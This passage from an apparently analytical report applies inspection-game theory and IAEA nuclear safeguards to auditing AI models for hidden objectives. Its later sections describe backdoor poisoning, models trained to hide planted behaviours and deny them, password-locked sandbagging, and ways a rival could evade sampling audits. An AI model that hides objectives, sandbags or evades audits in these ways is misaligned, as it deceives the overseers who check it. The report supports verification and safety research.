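*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes a "strategic incentive effect", in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. In equilibrium, rewarding inspectors for catches should therefore reduce crime without increasing inspections. In the last row of the table, doubling the auditor's benefit from a catch halves the hiding, but the auditor still checks half of the models.

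*Inducing Good Behavior*, a working paper by Nosenzo and co-authors, compares bonuses with fines in an inspection game. In equilibrium, a bonus for good behaviour can lead to more cheating. Suppose the auditor had to pay the rival 1 for every model that passed an audit. Each audit would then cost more, so the auditor would need more cheating to make auditing worthwhile, and hiding in the example would rise from 20 per cent to 36 per cent. A fine that goes to the auditor has the opposite effect, because it raises the benefit of a catch. In other experiments, however, rewards were more effective than sanctions. The players in those experiments acted as employers and employees, and employers could reward or punish whether or not they had inspected.

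A government or an AI company might follow the theory more closely than laboratory subjects do, because it can employ analysts to work out how the other side will respond and has much more at stake. Careful calculation seemed to favour deterrence when the audit frequency was fixed. But when the auditor is free to cut back, a rival that calculates well is more likely to notice that the auditor is reluctant to keep paying for audits that find nothing.

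### Announcing the plan and being bound by it

The auditor can escape the mixed equilibrium by committing to an audit rate that it can't later reduce. Suppose that, before the rival trains its models, the auditor binds itself to check 51 per cent of them at random. Hiding then carries a 25.5 per cent chance of exposure and is worth 0.745 − 0.765 = −0.02 on average, so the rival always complies. The auditor spends 0.51 per model and loses nothing to hidden objectives, whereas in the mixed equilibrium it lost 2.

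In inspector leadership, which Maschler introduced in 1966, the auditor commits to an audit rate in advance. It checks almost exactly as many models as before, but hiding falls from 20 per cent to zero because the auditor can no longer respond to good behaviour by auditing less. Without the commitment, an auditor that saw the rival complying would save money by skipping the next audit, and the rival would know it.

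The paradox also disappears if the auditor commits first. If the rival's loss is 7, committing to check 26 per cent of models deters it and cuts the auditor's costs by about half. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version for an authority that audits many claimants, such as applicants for welfare benefits, and commits to its audit policy first. A heavier penalty never leaves it worse off, because the authority can lower the chance of an audit in proportion, which keeps each claimant's expected penalty the same and saves money on audits.

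Committing to an audit rate just below the threshold is worse for the auditor than making no commitment. If the auditor binds itself to check 49 per cent of models, the rival gains slightly by hiding an objective, so it hides one in every model. The auditor's average loss rises to about 8 per model, four times its loss in the mixed equilibrium. Both sides can calculate the threshold only roughly, so the auditor needs to commit to a rate somewhat above its estimate. If its audits find 45 per cent of hidden objectives rather than 50, it has to check about 56 per cent of models.

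Even auditing at exactly the threshold rate is risky. In an example from Das and colleagues, a claimant entitled to 1 can falsely claim 2, but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. Auditing a quarter of the larger claims leaves such claimants indifferent between honesty and lying. The authority gains 15/8 per claimant if they all tell the truth, but only 1/4 if they all lie. Das and colleagues assume the worst case, so their authority always does better by auditing slightly more than a quarter.

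von Stengel makes the more hopeful assumption that a player who is exactly indifferent complies. His argument is that the inspector could otherwise raise the inspection probability by a tiny amount and make compliance strictly better. The two treatments lead to the same practical advice, which is to announce a plan somewhat stricter than the calculated minimum.

Leadership also fits how often parties comply better than the mixed equilibrium does, since the mixed equilibrium predicts regular cheating. Avenhaus and Canty observe in *Inspector Leadership* that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. This does not prove that commitment deters cheating, however, because many of those parties may never have wanted to cheat.

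### When the auditor has a fixed number of audits

An agreement might allow a set number of audits, such as five for every ten models. The rival has to hand over a model for each audit, so it knows when an audit takes place and can count how many remain. Dresher's 1962 game has this structure, and its solution shows how much a quota can achieve.

The smallest case, with two models, one audit and one objective to hide, is the same as the smuggler's two-night game, with a prize of 1 and a loss of 1 for being caught. The audits in the running example lead to the same numbers. Each finds an objective half the time, so the rival loses 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average by hiding one in an audited model. The auditor loses whatever the rival gains, and the auditor's payoffs are as follows.

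| | Rival complies in the first model | Rival hides in the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor checks the first model | −1 | +1 |
| Auditor saves the audit | 0 | −1 |

The entries for a rival that complies in the first model include the outcome for the second model. In the second model, the rival hides an objective if the audit has been used up and otherwise complies again.

Let *x* be the chance that the auditor checks the first model. The auditor's average payoff is −*x* if the rival complies in the first model, and *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1 if the rival hides an objective there. The auditor gets its highest guaranteed average payoff when these are equal, which happens at *x* = 1/3. It then averages −1/3 whatever the rival does. The rival likewise hides an objective in the first model with probability 1/3.

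The same method solves longer games. After each model, the players face a game with one model fewer and either the same number of audits or one fewer. Solving the shortest games first supplies the entries for the payoff tables of longer ones. Game theorists call this a recursive solution, and Dresher proved a formula that replaces the whole chain of calculations. For *n* models, *m* audits and one hidden objective, with the payoffs above, the auditor's payoff is

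−C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items out of *n*. With two models and one audit, this is −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3. For ten models, it gives the gains in the last column below. Dresher did not work out how often the auditor should check each model, so the middle column uses von Stengel's later solution.

| Audits for ten models | Chance of auditing the first model | Rival's average gain, compared with no audits |
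|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 82% |
| 3 | 26% | 48% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 48% | 4% |

The auditor audits less often at first, because having audits left near the end is valuable. With five audits for ten models, it checks the first model 40 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent that an even spread would give. With only one audit, the first nine models are equally likely to receive it, and the tenth is twice as likely as any of them.

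Von Stengel's general formula allows for any penalty and for several violations of different value. Let *b* be the penalty as a multiple of the prize at stake, and let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*ₖ be the prizes for the first, second and later successful violations. The auditor's payoff is −*t*/*s*, where

*s*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *b*^(*m* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *m*

*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = Σ *r*ᵢ C(*n* − *i*, *m*), summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

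and the chance of auditing the next model is *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*). This version assumes that an inspection never misses a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger also treat versions of Dresher's game in which inspectors miss violations or raise false alarms.

The reward can grow with each success. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. A developer might similarly gain little from one compromised model and much more from a generation of them.

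The chance of auditing the next model does not depend on *r* or *k*, so an auditor can follow the best plan without knowing how many objectives the rival means to hide, what they are worth, or whether it has already hidden one in an unaudited model. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its prize. With a flat fine, the auditor would have to guess how many objectives the rival had already hidden.

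Von Stengel also drops the assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss. Catching a violation is usually bad for the inspector too, because it means the inspections failed to deter. Suppose that in the two-model game, catching the rival is half as bad for the auditor as missing a hidden objective. The auditor then loses 2/3 on average if it can't commit to its plan and 1/3 if it can, because with commitment the rival no longer hides anything in the first model while an audit remains. The rival's average gain is 1/3 in both cases.

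Commitment does not stop the rival from hiding objectives once the audits run out. With a quota of five audits for ten models, a rival that sees the fifth audit used on the eighth model can hide objectives in the last two without risking an audit. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If each model independently had a 51 per cent chance of being audited, the rival would face the same risk with the tenth model as with the first. But the auditor's workload would vary, usually between three and seven audits for every ten models.

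### What could bind an AI auditor

An announcement alone doesn't bind the auditor, because the auditor can change its mind and the rival knows it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector decides whether to inspect with a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose odds the other side can verify. Both sides of an AI agreement could watch such a draw each time a developer registered a finished model. The draw has to come after registration, since a developer that knew which models would escape an audit could put its hidden objectives in those models.

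The commitment to audit can weaken later if a legislature funds audits annually, because years of clean audits look like evidence that they are unnecessary and the legislature will be tempted to cut the budget. An inspectorate has less reason to skip an audit if it already has several years of money that it can spend only on audits. In the mixed equilibrium, paying in advance brings the cost of one more audit close to zero, which also lowers the share of models with hidden objectives, *c*/(*dB*).

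A lottery and a protected budget can guarantee that an audit takes place, but not that it is thorough. An auditor could save money by quietly doing less, and although the rival sees inspectors arrive, it may be unable to tell a thorough audit from a perfunctory one. The rival would then have to guess both the detection rate and the auditor's intentions.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a remedy for a similar problem in training AI models. One model flags answers it believes are wrong, and a judge reviews every flagged answer plus a random sample of the unflagged ones. An auditor that stayed silent to avoid effort would therefore risk being caught. For audits between rivals, a third party could re-examine a random selection of the models that passed. Both sides would have to trust the third party with their models, and its audits would also miss some hidden objectives.

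### Two language models in the same game

The solver that Agarwal and colleagues trained at Princeton faces the incentive calculation described earlier, but their auditor model has incentives too. The auditor earns a reward for each wrong answer it catches, pays a cost for every audit and pays an extra cost for auditing a sound answer. In the equilibrium, the share of sound answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + extra cost of auditing a sound answer)

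The solver's punishment does not appear in this formula, so the paradox of penalties also applies to language models. With a reward of 10, an audit cost of 1 and no extra cost, 90 per cent of answers are sound. If auditing a sound answer costs a further 5, the share falls to 60 per cent. The extra cost also matters between rival states, because offending an honest partner with an audit makes the auditor more reluctant to ask for another.

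Agarwal and colleagues add that players who adjust gradually do not generally settle at this equilibrium. Their behaviour can keep shifting as each responds to the other's last change. The researchers therefore had a controlling program adjust both models' rewards during training, aiming to keep the solver honest even with few audits.

In the experiment, the solver either wrote a short program to solve a problem or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote a test that it expected the program to fail or stayed silent. The researchers ran each program against known correct tests to find out who was right. They valued a correct program that drew no complaint at 1, a caught bug at 0.5, a refusal to answer at 0.1, a false accusation at −0.3 and a missed bug at −1. After each of 80 rounds of training, the controller scored the results and chose one of eight reward schemes for the next round,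 favouring those that had done well.

At the start, 61.9 per cent of all the solver's responses were incorrect programs. After training with changing rewards, this fell to 28.6 per cent. Three other methods, two with fixed rewards and one that trained the solver without an auditor, ended between 59.8 and 62.2 per cent. The reported 52 per cent reduction is relative to the best of these three.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On a separate set of 400 programming tasks, it gave incorrect programs 56.75 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one of the fixed-reward methods, but it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall than that method. Agarwal and colleagues describe the change more as a shift in when the solver attempts a problem than as the result of a more aggressive auditor. For a developer, the equivalent would be to hold back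 models it was unsure of, which is different from giving up a plan to deceive.

The researchers also ran each method only once, on a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Programming tests show clearly whether an answer is right, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective may never learn what it missed.

A deeper limitation of the study as evidence about states is that one designer controlled both players' rewards and changed them whenever the results were poor. No one can do that for rival governments, which must agree on audits and penalties in advance. The solver also did not plan ahead, while a government can predict how the auditor will behave next year and wait. The experiment supports the claim that adjusting both sides' incentives together can work better than fixing them once, but it cannot show how a rival would act when it has a reason to conceal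 something and time to prepare.

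## What did nuclear safeguards learn about deterrence by partial detection?

Governments' longest experience with imperfect inspection is in nuclear safeguards. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them, and the IAEA checks that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories into bombs. Because its inspectors cannot measure every gram, the agency had to decide how much missing material they should be able to detect, how quickly, and how often it would accept a failure to detect it.

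*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements, gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. That wording is too general to plan inspections from, and an IAEA booklet from the early 1980s lists four numbers that planners needed: the quantity that counts as significant, the time allowed for detecting a loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm.

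### The four numbers

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacturing. The time limit depends on how quickly the country could turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built the workshops and practised with dummy components. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition, in which the IAEA applied them to countries where it had not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

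| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

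The agency reasoned that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and by that standard the one-month goal is too loose. A country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, so inspectors who met the goal might still arrive three weeks late. Roberts adds in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility, and that many of these facilities pose very little risk.

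In 2001 the IAEA used 90 per cent as its "high" probability of detection and 20 per cent as its "low" one, and by 2022 it also had a medium level of 50 per cent. It set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less in 2001 and gave 1 per cent as a typical value in 2022. Inspection deters a country when the probability of detection exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is what the country gains if it cheats undetected and *L* is what it loses if caught. A 20 per cent chance of detection therefore deters a country that would lose more than four times what it would gain, and a 90 per cent chance deters one that would lose more than a ninth of what it would gain.

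The IAEA did not make that calculation. Its detection goals include no estimate of what a country would gain from a bomb or lose by being caught. It calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and claims only that deterrence probably rises with the ability to detect. So it set numerical goals for detection and relied on those to deter.

### Checking a sample

Suppose a store holds *n* sealed containers, a country has emptied *r* of them, and an inspector opens *m* at random. It is easiest to work out the chance that the inspector misses them all. The first empty container escapes if it is among the *n* − *m* that stay closed, which has probability (*n* − *m*)/*n*. If it escapes, *n* − 1 containers remain, of which *n* − *m* − 1 stay closed, and the second empty container has to be one of those. Continuing through all *r* of them gives

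chance of missing = (*n* − *m*)/*n* × (*n* − *m* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × … × (*n* − *m* − *r* + 1)/(*n* − *r* + 1)

An inspector who checks 20 of 100 containers at random has a 20 per cent chance of finding a single empty one. If five are empty, the probability that all five go unchecked is 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or 32 per cent, so the same 20 checks detect the larger theft 68 per cent of the time.

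The IAEA simplifies this by treating every fraction in the chain as equal to the first, which makes the chance of missing (1 − *m*/*n*)^*r*. For five empty containers this gives 67 per cent detection instead of 68. Rearranging it gives the number of containers to check for a chosen probability of missing, β:

*m* = *n*(1 − β^(1/*r*))

The significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, determines *r*, the number of containers a country must empty. If each container holds 2 kg, *r* is 4. In a store of 100 containers, the inspector has to open 44 for a 90 per cent chance of detection, 16 for 50 per cent and 6 for 20 per cent.

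A country that knows this could take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers, instead of emptying whole ones, and still collect 8 kg. Every container inspectors sampled would then be short, but by only 4 per cent. *Nuclear Engineering International*, a trade magazine, puts the relative uncertainty of on-site radiation measurements at 1 to 10 per cent, and that of laboratory analysis at 0.1 to 1 per cent. The cruder instruments would not detect the missing 80 grams. Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks, which catch empty containers, with a few precise ones, which catch small losses spread across many containers.

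The IAEA splits detection into selection probability, the chance that the sample includes a falsified item, and identification probability, the chance that the measurement exposes it. These correspond to the audit frequency *q* and the detection rate *d*. If one of 100 containers is short of material and the inspector checks 20 with an instrument that recognises a shortfall half the time, the chance of detection is 10 per cent rather than 20. The agency assumes in its basic sampling formula that identification is certain, and it warns that actual detection may be lower than the chosen level.

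### Balancing the books

Counting containers does not work in a plant that dissolves, mixes and reshapes its material. There the IAEA relies on accountancy. The plant adds what it received to its opening stock, subtracts what it shipped and compares the result with what it finds in a physical inventory. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

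If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If it finds only 112 kg, 8 kg are unaccounted for, which is a significant quantity. But each of these four figures is a measurement with some error. If the errors are independent, with standard errors of 1, 4, 2 and 2 kg, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5 kg. The shortfall is then 1.6 standard errors.

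Whether that should raise an alarm depends on how many false alarms the inspectors will accept. If errors are normally distributed, a plant that has diverted nothing will show a shortfall of more than 1.645 standard errors 5 per cent of the time. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate therefore set the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, and this plant is just below it.

A real loss moves the whole distribution upwards. If a country has removed an amount *M* and the standard error is σ, the shortfall averages *M*, and the chance that it exceeds the alarm level is

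detection probability = Φ(*M*/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For 95 per cent detection the bracket must equal 1.645, so *M* must be 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors.

| Real loss, in standard errors | Chance of an alarm with 5% false alarms | Chance of an alarm with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 37% |
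| 3.3 | 95% | 83% |
| 4 | 99% | 95% |

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of exploiting this system. In "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), a country keeps accurate records and hopes that measurement error will hide the loss. In "diversion into D", it records the missing material as still present, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the container themselves and checking the result against the declared figure.

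### When the error is larger than a bomb

The method fails in plants that handle a great deal of plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. According to BioEd Online, the nuclear industry puts the typical accounting error of such a plant at about 1 per cent, while independent experts have argued that it is 3 to 5 per cent.

If we treat the industry's 1 per cent as the standard error, a hypothetical plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A country would have to remove 3.3 times as much, about 264 kg or enough for 33 bombs, to face a 95 per cent chance of detection. If it removed only 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if it removed nothing. An alarm would therefore be weak evidence that the country had taken enough for one bomb.

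To detect the loss of 8 kg with 95 per cent probability, the plant would have to keep its error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent. Taking more measurements helps only up to a point, because random errors partly cancel out over a year but a miscalibrated instrument errs in the same direction every time.

Whether missing plutonium looks suspicious depends heavily on the assumed measurement error, as Japan's Tokaimura plant shows. Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, which an official acknowledged was 206 kg less than the initial estimate. The newspaper said the missing amount was enough for 25 bombs, which is right at 8 kg each. The shortfall is 2.9 per cent of the roughly 7,100 kg expected. If the standard error on the total was 1 per cent, the shortfall was 2.9 standard errors, well above the alarm level. If it was 3 per cent, the shortfall was less than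 one standard error and needed no special explanation. The official blamed mostly measuring shortcomings and miscalculations.

Part of the difficulty is that a plant's plutonium accounts start from the reactor operator's estimate, because spent fuel is too radioactive for anyone to measure its plutonium directly. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the average uncertainty of one such estimate at about 10 per cent and warned that large plants might lose significant quantities of plutonium without detecting the loss.

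The British plant at Sellafield once listed nearly 30 kg of plutonium as missing. The UK Atomic Energy Authority said the amount was "within international standards" and that nothing suggested a real loss (Los Angeles Times, *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*). That may well have been correct, but the standards allowed a discrepancy of almost four significant quantities.

Besides accountancy, inspectors at such a plant use seals, cameras and radiation monitors, which do not depend on the balance of the accounts, so the 6 per cent in the example is what accountancy contributes to *p*. Even so, quoting only the agency's 90 per cent level for sampling would be very misleading about the chance of catching a thief there.

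### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

The IAEA reported no diversion of nuclear material in its first twenty years of safeguards. That record would be the same whether inspections had deterred countries, no inspected country had wanted a bomb, or inspectors had missed a diversion. The agency leaned towards the second explanation. Its early-1980s booklet called assurance the chief value of safeguards and deterrence a subsidiary purpose, and another booklet in the series said that deterrence mattered in "very few cases, if any". An IAEA article records complaints that emphasizing timely detection and deterrence diminished the importance of countries' basic promise to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

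In June 1981 Israel attacked a nuclear research centre in Iraq. The IAEA insisted that Iraq had been meeting its safeguards obligations and that the inspections planned for the main reactor would have been more than adequate to detect a diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The IAEA acknowledges that its system had until then focused mainly on what countries declared.

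The detection probabilities applied only to material in the accounts. If four of 100 containers are empty, an inspector who checks 44 has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, but the calculation starts from a list that the inspected country wrote. Routine inspection had almost no chance of detecting a site missing from the list.

The IAEA had seen the gap in principle. In the same booklet, it wrote that the risk of detection should be high enough to make a country that wanted a bomb choose another route over secretly diverting safeguarded material. The alternatives it named were leaving the treaty on three months' notice or building a separate fuel cycle without safeguards. By this definition, safeguards could succeed at deterring diversion even if the country went on to build a weapon. Whether or not inspections pushed Iraq towards secret sites, the overall detection probability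 *p* depends on the route the violator picks.

In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a review of how to check that a country's declarations were complete as well as accurate. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For example, they may wipe surfaces at locations outside their normal inspections and test the cloths for traces of nuclear material. If the agency finds no sign of undeclared activity in a country that has accepted the protocol, it can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may then inspect some declared facilities less. It first reached that conclusion about a country in 1999.

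The agency also stopped treating similar facilities the same way in every country. It now analyses the routes by which a particular country could obtain material for a bomb and plans inspections around them. The IAEA says this analysis involves no judgement about a country's intentions, so the plan still doesn't account for what the country would gain from a bomb. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) instead models how inspections are divided among countries as a game with many players, and looks for the conditions under which the inspections would deter each country.

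According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the agency's director of safeguards has conceded that even the protocol's wider access cannot ensure that inspectors will find every undeclared activity at undeclared locations.

### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments could not settle how much detection governments should demand. The IAEA admitted that nobody could derive its detection goals from "physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to play a part. It called the values provisional, but its figure for plutonium is still 8 kg.

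The test-ban dispute over whether to allow three or seven on-site inspections a year raises the same problem in a simpler form, and the sampling formula shows how much the four extra visits might have added to deterrence. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments leave 20 suspicious tremors a year unexplained, one of them is a secret test, and a visit to the site of a test always reveals it. Three random visits catch the test 15 per cent of the time, and seven catch it 35 per cent of the time. Three visits therefore deter a government whose loss if caught is more than about 5.7 times its gain if undetected, while seven deter one whose loss is more than about 1.9 times its gain. The choice between three and seven matters only for a government whose loss lies between those two multiples. With 200 unexplained tremors, the probabilities drop to 1.5 and 3.5 per cent, and even seven visits deter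 only a government whose loss is at least about 28 times its gain.

Seismologists could estimate the number of unexplained tremors, but they had no special knowledge of how much the Soviet Union would gain from a secret test or suffer if caught. Without those figures, nobody could judge whether a given number of inspection visits was adequate. The technical questions were also open to argument, because a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what would follow if the evader was caught. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so the gap between three and seven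 visits does not fully explain the failure to agree.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as how far inspectors may go and whether a country can refuse them. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, a treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to political conditions, above all to whether both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. They chose the score's weights themselves during a two-day research event, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the two treaties is too large to depend on the weights.

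### What an AI auditor could borrow

Under a limit on AI training runs, monitors would need to detect undeclared runs. Daley asks how large a run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. The IAEA asked the same questions about plutonium. Auditing a finished model for a hidden objective is harder, though parts of the nuclear system would still be useful.

Random sampling works wherever the auditor has a list of separate items, such as training documents. In the poisoning experiments by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a rival hid 250 such documents in a training set of 100 million, then by the IAEA's formula an auditor would have a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one by drawing about 277,000 at random, and a 90 per cent chance by drawing about 917,000. Other AI models could read them. But the auditor must also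 be able to recognise a malicious document, and the rival must have handed over the complete set. A rival would delete the 250 documents from the copy it submits. As in Iraq, careful sampling of an incomplete list would find nothing, and it would also miss any models the rival never declares.

A provision of the safeguards agreements may be more valuable. It lets the IAEA's governing board act when the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, even if nobody has shown that it has. The IAEA's 1980s booklet lists persistent refusal of inspectors and restrictions on their equipment among the possible grounds. By then, the agency's head had made only two such reports, and both cases were later resolved. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a rival could not escape detection just by withholding the weights or the training records, because the auditor could report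 the refusal itself.

Material accountancy has no counterpart inside an AI model. Plutonium that enters a plant must leave it, stay in it or go missing, so inspectors can look for missing material by comparing what entered with what left and what remains. A network trained with a hidden objective can have exactly as many parameters as one trained without it, so counting them would not reveal the objective.

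An auditor could instead keep accounts of computing time, comparing what a developer's chips did with what it declared. Large undeclared training runs might show up. But a developer might need only a little extra training to plant an objective in a declared model. If the accounts had a standard error of 1 per cent and the extra training used 0.1 per cent of the total, the discrepancy would be a tenth of a standard error. The same is true of 8 kg of plutonium missing from the 8-tonne plant, where the alarm goes off 6 per cent of the time when material is missing and 5 per cent when it is not.

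A hidden objective also has no minimum quantity. Inspectors use the 8 kg figure to decide which losses they can ignore and, through *r*, how many containers to open. Nobody knows the smallest change to a model that would give a rival a serious advantage. The 250-document figure comes from one set of experiments with one kind of backdoor, and a different objective might need fewer. An AI agreement would have to list the highest-priority kinds of concealment and set a detection goal for each, which would also show a rival what the auditors had decided not to look for.

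Nuclear safeguards and AI audits differ most in measurement error. Nuclear inspectors calibrate their instruments on samples of known composition. The IAEA also estimates its errors from years of paired measurements, in which the plant and the inspector each measured the same item. An AI auditor can build reference samples too, by planting objectives in its own models and testing whether its staff find them. But a rival can design its hidden objective to differ from every example the auditors have practised on, while its plutonium gives off the same radiation as the reference sample whatever the rival intends.

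## How often do audits of neural networks find a planted objective?

Several research groups have built reference samples of this kind by planting objectives in AI models. They estimate the detection rate, *d*, from how often a search finds these objectives. Estimating the false-alarm rate, *a*, requires models with nothing planted in them, which many studies don't include. This is a serious gap, because an auditor who accused every model of hiding something would have a perfect detection rate.

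The results can be compared with the chance of detection needed to deter a rival from hiding an objective. If being caught cancels the rival's gain, the minimum is 25 per cent when it would also lose three times that gain, 50 per cent when the loss equals the gain, and 90 per cent when the loss is a ninth of the gain.

### Four blind teams and one model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One of these biases was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and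 colleagues, 2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation reported that only auditors with access to the weights and the training data found a planted goal. It appears to be describing this exercise. If so, the team that failed was the one that could only query the model.

Three of the four teams succeeded, a rate of 75 per cent, but with so few teams the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent, which includes all three thresholds. The only model the teams investigated did have a hidden objective, so the exercise did not measure the false-alarm rate. The same people could not repeat the exercise because they now knew the answer.

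### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a program that can repeat an audit as often as needed. They started from Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion weights, and planted 14 behaviours in copies of it. One copy subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

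The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on example chats that display it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when questioned, using one of two methods, the stronger of which explicitly penalised earlier confessions. These combinations produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then had to name ten candidate behaviours. The audit counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools.

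Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many opening passages, which the target continued as raw text instead of answering as an assistant. A similar tool, which had the target write the user's next message, reached 53.2 per cent. This tool exposed the bias towards Anthropic in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker concealment training. The target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent compared how the target treated people from different laboratories.

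Tools that read the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Sometimes the agent failed to use evidence it had. With a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool found internal features related to the input formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

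A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty did worst, at 22.3 per cent overall. The altered models often admitted to misconduct they had never been trained for, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent's success rate varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Across all tools, it was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example chats and had the stronger concealment training, and no tool beat ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points. The rate also varied widely by behaviour. In ordinary chat, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64.

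A rival can choose what to hide and how to hide it, and it does not have to train its AI on documents that describe the hidden objective. The 22 per cent detection rate is therefore a better guide than the 58 per cent rate to what a careful rival would face.

Even 22 per cent may overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. Every target had a hidden behaviour and the agent was told to find it, so the benchmark doesn't measure what the agent would report on a clean model. The agent also had ten guesses. A list of ten suspicions, one of them right, is a useful start to an investigation but could hardly justify a penalty.

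### An audit with innocent models in it

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested directly whether auditors raise false alarms. A model sandbags when it hides its real abilities during tests, which a developer might want if an agreement restricted powerful models. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models, of which two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password and three were benign. To mislead the auditors, the red team also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

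A "blue team" of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. To win outright, it had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that any benign model was, and it had to present evidence that a referee found clear enough.

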